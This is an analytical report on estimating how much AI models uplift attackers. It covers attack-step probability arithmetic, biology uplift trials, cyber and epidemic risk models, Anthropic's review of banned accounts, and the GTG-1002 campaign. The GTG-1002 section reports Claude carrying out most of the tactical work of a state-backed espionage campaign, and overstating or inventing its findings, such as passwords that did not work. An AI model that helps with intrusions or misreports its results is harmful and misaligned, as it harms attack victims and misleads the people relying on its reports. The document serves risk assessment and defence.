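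If the hands-on work is much harder, with a 0.02 chance of success, the total chance is 0.288 percent without AI and 0.648 percent with it. The ratio is still 2.25, because the hands-on chance is the same in both products and cancels out, but the gain shrinks to 0.36 points. An analyst who reported only the ratio would miss the bottleneck. A different model that raised the hands-on chance from 0.02 to 0.1, and helped with nothing else, would add about 1.15 points, roughly three times as much.

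### Repeated attempts and linked steps

A determined attacker may try more than once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to both versions of the example.

| Chance at hands-on step | Attempts | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7.2% | 16.2% | 2.25 | 9.0 |
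| 0.5 | 10 | 52.6% | 82.9% | 1.6 | 30.3 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 97.6% | Over 99.9% | 1.02 | 2.4 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.29% | 0.65% | 2.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 2.8% | 6.3% | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 13.4% | 27.8% | 2.1 | 14.3 |

The profile should include how many attempts the attacker can make, because that number affects how much AI adds. ISWAP could attack one base after another, while a lone bomber usually gets one chance. If the hands-on work is fairly easy, an attacker with fifty attempts would almost certainly succeed without AI, so AI adds almost nothing. But when the work is hard, the model's help makes more difference to an attacker who can keep trying.

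The formula overstates the chance of success when attempts fail for the same reason. Suppose one attacker in ten has the necessary skill and always succeeds, while the other nine never do. The average chance per attempt is 10 percent, so the formula gives a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts by the same attacker. The true figure is still 10 percent, because trying again doesn't help someone who lacks the skill. Arrest has a similar effect, because an attacker caught after the first failure can't try again.

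Retrying one step can help far more than repeating the whole attack. If the attacker can practice the hard step fifty times in private, and the tries are independent, the chance of completing that step rises from 2 percent to about 64 percent. The step then mostly stops limiting the attack, which has a 9 percent chance of success without AI and 21 percent with it.

The chances of success at different steps can also be linked. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives the example of a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations. That surgeon is probably good, so the chance of success at the eleventh is above average. Likewise, anyone who has managed difficult laboratory work is probably more capable than most people, and so more likely to manage the rest of a plot. Multiplying average success rates for the whole population would therefore underestimate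 the chance that the whole plot succeeds. It can also overestimate that chance, for example if buying supplies for one step alerts the police before the next.

The analyst can correct for this by estimating the chance that this attacker succeeds at each step given success at all the earlier ones. Multiplying these conditional chances gives the correct overall chance of success even if the steps are linked, though conditional chances are harder to estimate.

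### Where the step values come from

The attacker's own record is the natural place to start, but it seldom contains enough attempts to estimate a success rate. By the usual statistical standard, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below about 5 percent, and the fact that researchers pick attackers who succeeded weakens even that conclusion. The motorcycle jump is a rare case where attempts were counted, and 8 of 26 riders (31 percent) reportedly made it. But all of them had the chatbot's advice, so there is no baseline of riders without it for comparison.

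Databases of past plots cover more cases than a profile of one attacker. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used one in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* to find how often plotters who apparently meant to release a harmful agent did so. They did so in 55 percent of 387 chemical plots, 26 percent of 89 biological plots and 7 percent of 42 radiological plots. These rates measure only whether plotters got as far as using the weapon, so they don't show at which step the others failed.

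The estimate also depends on which past attempts the attacker is compared with. In the database Righetti used, terrorists obtained a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in 45 percent of 581 recorded attempts. Individuals seeking biological agents obtained them in only 21 percent of 48 attempts. Righetti adds that such databases probably contain too many successes, because successes are easier to observe than attempts.

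When no suitable cases exist, analysts borrow figures from other fields or ask experts. Engineers' tables of human error give a failure rate of about 30 percent for new and complex tasks. Righetti treated the practical obstacles outside the laboratory as four such tasks, which gives about a 25 percent chance of overcoming all four. This is a useful check on other estimates, but the 30 percent figure does not come from data on people hiding from the police.

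All of these methods mainly estimate the baseline. The best evidence of what a model adds comes from human uplift studies.

### Trials with volunteers

Gupta and colleagues list eleven studies from 2023 to 2026, including their own. The early ones are now mainly of historical interest. A classroom exercise in 2023 had no control group. In 2024, RAND compared 15 teams planning biological attacks, OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students, and Anthropic tested 30 experts. None found statistically significant uplift, but they tested models from the era of GPT-4 and Claude 3.

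The 2025 trials were small. Anthropic ran two, one in a laboratory and one comparing people with and without its Claude 4 models. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a laboratory pilot with ten people. Three much larger studies followed in 2026. The table leaves out an Amazon exercise in which experts scored a model's answers, because no volunteers used the model.

| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
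|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, laboratory (2025) | 8 | Hands-on biology | No evidence of uplift |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) | 10 | Hands-on biology | AI group did better, but too few people to be sure |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 trial (2025) | 8 to 10 per group | Obtaining biological weapons, on paper | 2.53 times the control group's score with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | Accuracy about 5% without AI, over 17% with it |
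| Hong and colleagues (2026) | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 6.6% completed the main tasks without AI, 5.2% with it |
| Gupta and colleagues (2026) | 527 non-experts | Written attack plans | Uplift above the set threshold only for radiological plans |

The laboratory trial is the most relevant to the dispute over tacit knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did, compared with five of the 76 without.

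With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, people with AI were also more likely to reach the step.

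Growing cells also proved easier in the trial than experts had expected, with 55 percent of the internet group and 69 percent of the AI group succeeding. Experts had thought it would depend on tacit knowledge, since it requires sterile technique and an eye for whether the cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People did much worse at assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. A stronger model might well fix this, because the problem is more a lack of knowledge than of manual skill.

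Zhang and colleagues tested knowledge and reasoning, without any laboratory work. Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices didn't use them well. The sample is smaller than it looks, because only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 typically did a single coding task each.

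On a long virology task in that study, novices scored 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of what AI could add. However, part of the instructions was missing and the models refused some requests, which complicates the comparison. If the researchers are right, an attacker who already has a good manual would gain less from a model than one who doesn't. This could apply to many real attackers, since British investigators found bomb-making manuals in most of the lone-attacker cases in Gill's confidential sample.

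The computer and laboratory results concern different steps, so they conflict less than they seem to. In the four-step example, applying Zhang and colleagues' result would raise the estimated chance of learning the method, while applying Hong and colleagues' result would leave the estimated chance of succeeding at the hands-on work roughly unchanged. The total gain would then depend on how hard the hands-on work was for that attacker.

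Gupta and colleagues compared whole plans written for fictional attackers. Some participants planned with a pre-release model from the start, some had only the internet, and others planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which involved AI. The study counted uplift as material only if the same measure showed a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of its scale in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard. After the developer added safeguards, a retest found no material uplift from the model.

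Nobody carried out these plans, so the grades are opinions about what would have worked. If the specialists overestimated how much a well-written plan helps an attacker, the study overstates uplift. The study could also understate uplift, because a real attacker can keep asking the model for help when something goes wrong.

### Whether volunteers resemble the attacker

A trial's result applies to a profiled attacker only if the participants resemble the attacker in the ways that affect the result. About four in five of Hong and colleagues' participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers gave them a working laboratory, paid them by the hour and did not allow them to study at home. A real attacker would have to buy equipment and avoid attention, but could study at any hour and ask a friend for help.

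Gupta and colleagues excluded people with too little training as well as people with too much. Volunteers for the chemical and biological plans needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject, because the researchers thought that people with no technical training couldn't act on a model's guidance. That rule would probably have excluded the Norwegian attacker, who left school without a diploma and still built a working bomb without AI. The participants then read a page about a fictional attacker's life and motives. The page might help them imagine what the attacker would want, but it can't give them the same patience or willingness to take risks.

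Time is probably the largest difference. Righetti estimates that about a third of would-be attackers who put in at least a month of effort would continue for three months, 8 percent for a year and 4 percent for two years. In a related survey of experts, most of the predicted successes among science graduates came from people who kept going for at least a year. An eight-week trial ends long before that, so its results may apply more to the many attackers who give up early than to the few determined ones.

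Groups also differ from volunteers in the help available to them. Hong and colleagues' participants worked alone and had four hours of general training with language models. No trial in the table tested an arrangement like ISWAP's, with outside trainers and specialists who could catch a chatbot's mistakes.

The result also depends on which models were tested. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer biology tools make fewer of these errors. Much stronger general models have also been released since the trial. Its lack of a clear gain is good evidence about how much mid-2025 models helped novices, but weak evidence about what the same people could do now.

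### A model of cyberattacks

Even a perfect estimate of one attacker's uplift would leave out how many attackers there are and how often they attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

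They built nine scenarios, each pairing a type of attacker with a target and a method. The attackers range across the five levels that RAND defined, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to top state hackers stealing secrets. The steps of each attack are ATT&CK tactics, and the experts estimated the chance of success at each step given success at the step before. Murray and colleagues calculate two kinds of uplift that an actor profile might inform:

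Volume uplift = (attempts per actor with AI × number of actors with AI) ÷ (attempts per actor at the baseline × number of actors at the baseline)

Efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success at the baseline

For example, suppose 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, and AI increases this to 120 gangs making 15 attempts each. The volume uplift is 1,800 ÷ 1,000 = 1.8. If AI also multiplies the chance of success by 2.25, as in the four-step example, the number of successful attacks rises about fourfold. A profile of one gang would show at most its increase from 10 attempts to 15 and the change in its success rate, but not the 20 new gangs.

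The distinction affects how an analyst should use an entry such as GREYVIBE's AI-generated images. Making these images belongs to the tactic Resource Development, which Murray and colleagues sometimes treat as certain to succeed, because a gang that fails to prepare launches fewer attacks. In those scenarios, making images faster would mainly raise the number of attempts. More convincing images would increase the chance of success at a later step, when a victim decides whether to trust the website.

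The models of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateurs' fraudulent emails. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could do every task in the researchers' two hacking benchmarks, and those estimates may be the better guide to today's models.

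In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. Part of this drop is probably an artifact of the method. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, and for the others the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts. Its answers included the argument that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which pulled the averages down. Where the researchers could compare the two sets of estimates, the human experts expected much larger increases than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

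Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They found little public data on how many attackers there are, how often they try, or how often each step works for a given type of attacker. Profiles could help with the last two if they recorded failures as well as successes.

### A model of epidemics caused by lone attackers

Righetti's model covers a single threat, an epidemic started by one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organization. It multiplies six parameters:

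1. the number of people with enough money to try
2. the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release grows into an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths
6. the expected number of deaths in such an epidemic

Righetti compares today's baseline with a future in which AI passes two tests. In these tests, AI enables an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus in a three-month trial, and it helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges finds satisfactory. The estimated chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15 percent a year to about 1 percent, before any new safeguards. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

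The summary table mislabels the model's third parameter, a success rate, as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped". The model's formula multiplies by an "Operational Success Rate", which the detailed table gives as 65 percent for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 26 percent for everyone else. Treating these figures as success rates gives about 98,000 people who could carry out the work today, close to Righetti's figure of 89,000, whereas treating them as failure rates gives more than 230,000.

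The values are reported inconsistently. The summary table rounds or restates them as 67 and 33 percent, and the text at one point gives 50 percent for novices. The table below uses the detailed values, and its last row multiplies them by Righetti's 20 percent chance that a release becomes an epidemic.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
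| Could make the virus | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.05%, rising to 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12%, rising to 0.23% | 0.03%, rising to 0.69% | 0.01%, rising to 0.21% |

The last row adds up to about 0.15 percent at the baseline and 1.1 percent with AI. Righetti's figure with AI is 1.05 percent. It differs slightly because Righetti ran simulations over a range of values for each parameter instead of multiplying single values.

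About three quarters of the baseline risk comes from the small group with doctorates, but with AI, nearly four fifths comes from people without them. Righetti also assumes that people without doctorates are twice as likely to try if they know AI would help them, and no laboratory trial can test that assumption. Without the doubling, the same arithmetic gives a total of about 0.7 percent, so the assumption accounts for nearly half of the increase.

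Righetti's 90 percent ranges are wide and overlap, running from 0.02 to 1.4 percent at the baseline and from 0.15 to 13 percent with AI. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The experts' median rose from 0.2 to 0.6 percent. The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, so their agreement is only partly independent.

The 2026 laboratory trial, of which Righetti was a senior author, offers a rough check on whether AI had passed the first test. A standard calculation from its counts puts the plausible effect of AI between about 10 percentage points worse and 7 points better, so a 10-point gain from the models of mid-2025 was unlikely. But the trial was shorter and had simpler tasks than the one Righetti describes, and it can't show whether current models would pass.

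### What one profile can supply

Most of the parameters in these models describe populations, so a profile of one attacker can inform only some of them.

| Parameter | What one profile can contribute |
|---|---|
| Number of actors | Proof that one existed |
| Willingness to try | Nothing about how common it is, since the analyst chose someone who tried |
| Attempts and persistence | Good evidence, if the record has dates and includes failures |
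| Success at each step | Which steps worked and which caused trouble, but rarely a rate |
| Avoiding the police | Whether this attacker managed it, perhaps by luck |
| Damage | What past attacks caused, but little about a new kind of weapon |

An analyst profiling a named attacker in effect sets the number of actors and the willingness to try at one, then estimates this person's chance of success with and without AI. It is sensible to estimate this, but it differs from the risk to society, which AI might increase more by producing new attackers than by helping existing ones. In Righetti's model, even a large increase in science graduates' laboratory success has a limited effect unless more of them also want to try.

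A profile is also better suited to estimating a ratio than a difference. Steps that AI doesn't affect cancel out of the ratio, so the analyst doesn't need to know how likely the attacker was to complete them. Suppose the analyst knows how AI changes planning and learning in the four-step example, but knows only that the attacker's chance of completing the hands-on work is between 0.02 and 0.5. The ratio for a single attempt is 2.25 anywhere in that range. The difference, which determines how many more attacks would succeed, could be anything from 0.36 to 9 percentage points, a 25-fold range.

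## Testing profiles against a company's records of misuse

Estimating uplift from a profile would be much easier if a simple entry, such as the attacker's skill or number of techniques, showed who gains most from AI. Outsiders can hardly check this because they seldom see what attackers ask a model to do, but AI companies can see it for their own models. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, reviewed a year of Anthropic's records and found that skill and number of techniques were both poor guides.

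### How Anthropic chose and coded the accounts

The study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from using its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned other accounts for the same reason that year, but Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail to code.

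For each account, they summarized the activity, identified the behaviors in the summary and matched them to the version of ATT&CK then in use. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques. The average of about 17 observations per account is close to the median of 16 distinct techniques, so each technique apparently counts once per account. Someone who tried to steal passwords once would then get the same entry as someone who tried daily for a month.

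Guru and colleagues could not code behavior that the summary left out, just as with a press report, and they give no figure for how often two coders agreed. But they started from much better material than an outsider has, because Anthropic could see users' prompts and what those users had Claude do.

Anthropic's lists cover only what each user wanted from Claude, whereas an ordinary actor profile covers what a group did to its victims, with or without AI. About 67 percent of the accounts used Claude to develop malicious software, while 6.5 percent used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. The other accounts may never have got that far, or may have done it themselves with older tools.

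### A score that adds

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | Clear intent, technical skill, other intelligence about the actor, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0 to 30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

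Claude graded the users' technical skill from their prompts and their use of tools.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, so a zero anywhere makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them to find which cases most deserve defenders' attention, even when one factor is missing or unclear. Suppose a user gets 25 points for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and none for impact, because investigators have found no victim. Adding gives 55 out of 100. Multiplying the three fractions gives zero, so the account would get no attention until somebody had been harmed.

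Adding the points is the better rule for deciding whom to investigate, but it makes the score useless for predicting success. One impossible step would ruin the four-step attack described earlier, whereas a sum can be high even when one of its parts is zero. A user with 35, 20 and 0 points and another with 5, 20 and 30 both score 55, although the first might be a committed criminal who has achieved nothing and the second a careless experimenter whose program spread by accident. Guru and colleagues accept this limitation and state that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

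The score doesn't measure uplift either. A gang that robs companies with Claude's help can score highly for intent, skill and damage even if it robbed as many companies the year before without AI. Anthropic's investigators try to count only the consequences attributable to AI, but they have to judge this without seeing what the gang would otherwise have done.

### What a correlation of 0.28 means

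Skill is one component of the score, so the two would correlate somewhat even if skill were unrelated to the other components. Guru and colleagues therefore removed skill from the score and compared skill with the remainder. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between the number of techniques and the score was 0.27.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one measure that the other accounts for. Skill therefore accounts for about 8 percent of the variance in the rest of the score, and the number of techniques accounts for about 7 percent of the variance in the full score. If skill and the rest of the score both follow bell curves, the more skilled user in a random pair of accounts will also score higher on the rest about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

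Users' skill also had little to do with how many techniques they used. The least skilled averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study. Guru and colleagues write that five years ago, 16 techniques might have suggested a mature, well-resourced operation. An analyst who still makes that inference will overestimate the skill of many amateurs.

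Most of what these users did was familiar. The telecommunications company Verizon used eleven months of Anthropic's data in its 2026 report on data breaches. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations of AI-assisted malware involved less common techniques with few existing examples, according to theCUBE Research. CGTN (2026) quotes Verizon's conclusion that AI's main effect was "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", and its warning that this might soon be out of date. If AI mostly helps people do ordinary things faster and more often, lists of the techniques they use will look much like those of attackers who don't use AI.

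The true correlation between skill and the rest of the score may be stronger than 0.28. Claude had to infer skill from prompts, and an expert who types one-line requests could look like a beginner. If only half of the variation in Claude's skill grades reflected real differences in skill, the correlation with actual skill would be about 0.40, which is still only 16 percent of the variance. The choice of accounts could also have weakened the correlation, because unskilled users who did little harm probably left too thin a record to include. Including them would have made skill and harm look more closely related.

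The weak correlation doesn't contradict Cisco Talos' finding that skilled attackers accomplish much more with AI. Most of Anthropic's score concerns things other than what attackers accomplish, such as intent and the choice of interface. What they accomplish matters more for estimating uplift.

### Where in an attack people use AI

The stage of an attack at which people used Claude indicated risk better than the number of techniques they used it for. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues found no other technique that marked high risk nearly as well. This makes sense, because an attacker who is spreading through a network is already inside it, whereas one who is writing a malicious program is still preparing.

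However, part of the result may be circular. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement and a few similar activities "carry the highest per-actor risk weight" in their scoring. If these activities add extra points, accounts that engage in them will score higher. Some of the counts are also small. Remote services, which are ways to log in to other computers from a distance, are among the techniques most typical of the highest-risk accounts, but fewer than 12 accounts used Claude for them.

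The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, so anyone who tracked only that number would have missed the rise. The use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 percent, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent.

Guru and colleagues interpret the rise as users moving toward riskier work without becoming more skilled, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The score includes how far the model can enable the harm, so it could also rise because the models improved. The same people making the same requests would then look more dangerous. They might be, but only evidence of what they achieved could show that.

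### GTG-1002

The clearest argument against counting techniques is the case of GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude in September 2025 against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

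People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in between, including deciding what to examine next. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number, and several low-risk accounts used more. The researchers argue that GTG-1002 stood out because the AI chained the steps and carried them out with little human involvement, and ATT&CK had no code for that.

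Chaining concerns how an attacker gets from one step to the next. A team of ten people working through a network by hand for weeks could produce the same list of steps as one person who leaves an AI running overnight.

MITRE has since added the campaign to ATT&CK and coded it from published accounts. As of August 2026, the campaign's page had 26 entries. One records that the group obtained access to AI, and another that it used AI to generate content, but neither indicates how much the AI decided. None of the entries is a technique for lateral movement, although MITRE mentions lateral movement in its description of the campaign and Anthropic's own coding includes it. An outsider who relied on that page would therefore miss the entry that Anthropic found most informative.

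Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing ones, for behavior such as running a whole attack or selecting targets without a person. MITRE added some AI-enabled techniques in October 2026, so the gap may already be smaller. But a code that only marks AI control as present or absent would give the same label to an attacker who approves every step and one who approves none. A profile could avoid this by recording, for each technique, whether a person did it, the AI advised on it, or the AI carried it out.

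GTG-1002's perfect score of 100 is weaker evidence that chaining matters than it seems. The score required full marks in all three parts, and threat and impact account for 65 of the points. A state-backed group that broke into government agencies using Claude only as an adviser could also have scored very high. The published formula has no separate item for chaining, so readers can't tell how many points chaining contributed.

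### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers criticized Anthropic's original report almost immediately. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses that others can look for in their own networks. He added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, another specialist, djnn, objected that the report had no ATT&CK codes and little that anyone could verify.

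Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, a cybersecurity researcher, called the report a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of trying to frighten people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released such models, so it had a stake in the argument too.

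Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and co-wrote the 2026 study, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Those indicators may be enough for the organizations that received them, but they don't help an analyst who has only public evidence. The 2026 study partly answers djnn by giving the number of techniques and several of the codes. But the study comes from the same company, and MITRE's page relies on published accounts, so neither is independent confirmation. On the NATO scale, the claim that AI did most of the work deserves a 2 at best.

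Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. This makes Anthropic's account more believable, since a company that only wanted to advertise its model's power would have had little reason to include it. Claude's errors also lower the likely uplift, because the operators had to spend time checking its results.

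News coverage made the campaign sound more successful than it was. CyberScoop wrote that Anthropic's research described breaches of at least 30 organizations, but Anthropic reported about 30 targets and a handful of successes. An analyst who used CyberScoop's figure in a profile would overstate the group's floor several times over.

The most important criticism for estimating uplift came from Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, who pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up and which the group could have done with standard tools. Klein offered a rough baseline, telling CyberScoop that the work would have taken about ten people without AI. Klein also said that the hardest part was building the system that directed Claude, and that people had built it. The estimate of 80 to 90 percent covers the attacks but not that earlier work.

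Even if Klein's estimate is right, the uplift depends on who the attacker is. A state intelligence service can probably assign ten people to a campaign, so AI would mainly save labor. A lone criminal can't hire ten specialists and might be able to run a campaign only with a similar system. Anthropic states in a later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that publicly available software reproduces much of the system. Those attackers include two undergraduates at a Chinese university who looked for software flaws around the clock, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and warns that they aren't typical.

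GTG-1002 may not be typical of state hackers either. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd for a Chinese state group to use a closely monitored American model when it could have used a private one. She suggested the group wanted people to notice. If so, the case is a poor guide to how such groups use AI when they try to stay hidden.

### How much the test can settle

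The 832 accounts are a much larger sample than any public profile could provide, but they all come from one company. Someone who planned an attack with a rival's model and used Claude only to fix errors would appear to be a minor user. The sample also contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so it may miss the most careful attackers.

The same team designed the score, applied it and drew conclusions from it, but they did check whether the skill grades distorted the ranking. When they removed skill from the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This is reassuring about the skill grades, but it doesn't show that a high score means a large benefit from AI. Showing that would require comparing the scores with what attackers actually gained.

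The most serious limitation is the lack of any measure of success without AI. Guru and colleagues describe skill and number of techniques as weak predictors of uplift, but they measured how well each predicts a score of how concerning a case is.

Despite these problems, the study is good evidence against treating a long list of techniques as a sign that an attacker gains a lot from AI. Even if the true correlation were twice the reported 0.27, the number of techniques would account for less than a third of the variance in the score. The finding also fits Saha and colleagues' evidence that most groups' techniques are not distinctive. The choice of techniques still matters, because AI help inside a victim's network probably changes an attack more than AI help with a phishing email.

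The study is much weaker evidence against the slower method of estimating uplift one step at a time, because that method doesn't assume that more techniques mean more uplift. It requires a baseline for each step, which neither Anthropic's records nor an ATT&CK page contains.

A better test would follow groups that were already active before they used AI. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for large data thefts, who went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The size of the uplift depends on how long the same people took to do this before they used AI. Investigators of the collective's earlier thefts may have the dates needed to calculate that.

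## What a profile can bound: the floor and the ceiling

An analyst who can't calculate uplift may still be able to put an upper limit on it. If an attacker's chance of success is at least 5 percent without AI (the floor) and at most 40 percent with the best model available (the ceiling), AI adds at most 35 percentage points. A profile can often supply the floor, but only some of what an analyst needs for the ceiling.

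### What past behavior proves

The Norwegian attacker built his bomb without AI, so it sets a floor for his baseline. GREYVIBE's malicious programs set a floor only for what the group can do with AI's help. An analyst who treated them as the baseline would underestimate AI's uplift.

A floor can also drop, for example if the police arrest a gang's only good programmer or the gang's victims fix the weakness it exploited. The profile should therefore give the date and circumstances of each success.

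Past behavior never gives a ceiling, because attackers tend to use the simplest method that works. A gang that gets into companies by emailing links has little reason to use a secret software flaw, since defenders could fix the flaw once they saw it. Its profile would look the same whether the gang was saving such a flaw or had never found one. Similarly, ISWAP's fighters had no reason to try their motorcycle jump until a trench stopped them, and a profile written a week earlier would not have included it.

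The preference for simple methods does help with forecasting. In *Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke use the Islamic State's past adoption of technology to judge how it might plausibly use AI. But they warn counterterrorism agencies not to overlook open-source AI models or rare, extreme "Black Swan" events. A forecast of what an attacker will probably do can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, but a ceiling has to cover the unusual cases too.

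### How little silence proves

The public record can also omit techniques that an attacker uses all the time. Suppose each technique the attacker uses has a 30 percent chance of appearing in any one report. The chance that it appears in none of three independent reports is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34 percent. If the attacker uses 20 such techniques, about seven of them on average will be missing from all three reports.

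A report that doesn't mention a technique is still some evidence that the attacker didn't use it. An analyst who starts with a 50 percent estimate that the attacker used the technique should lower it to about 26 percent after three such reports. The drop should be larger for more visible techniques.

| Chance that one report mentions the technique | Chance that three reports all miss it | Reports needed to bring that below 5% |
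|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86% | 59 |
| 0.3 | 34% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 2 |

Almost any report on an attacker would mention a car bomb in a city center, so it belongs near the bottom of this table. A question typed into a chatbot belongs near the top because reports could easily leave it out, so three reports that don't mention AI are almost no evidence that the attacker didn't use it.

If all three reports rely on the same police statement, the chance of missing the technique goes back up to 70 percent.

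### Building a ceiling from its parts

Since the attacker's history can't supply a ceiling, the analyst has to build one from whatever limits the attacker.

| Part of the ceiling | What the profile supplies | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Money, time and helpers | Most of the evidence | Hidden funds, or help that nobody reported |
| Models within reach | Whether the attacker could pay for a model, run it or pass a background check | Which models are available, and on what terms |
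| Best performance of those models | Almost nothing | Tests of the models |
| Steps that AI doesn't help with | Where the attacker got stuck | Whether a model would have helped, which takes a human uplift study |

The last part can limit an attacker more than all the others. In the harder version of the four-step attack, the hands-on work had a 2 percent chance of success and reaching the target had a 60 percent chance. If a perfect adviser made planning and learning certain to succeed, a single attempt would have a 1 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2 percent chance of success, which is the ceiling however good models become at planning and teaching.

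But this ceiling depends on the attacker's patience. Fifty independent practice attempts at the hands-on step would raise the chance of completing it to about 64 percent, and the ceiling to about 38 percent. The profile provides evidence of the attacker's patience, but not of whether AI would also make each practice session more productive, which would raise the ceiling further.

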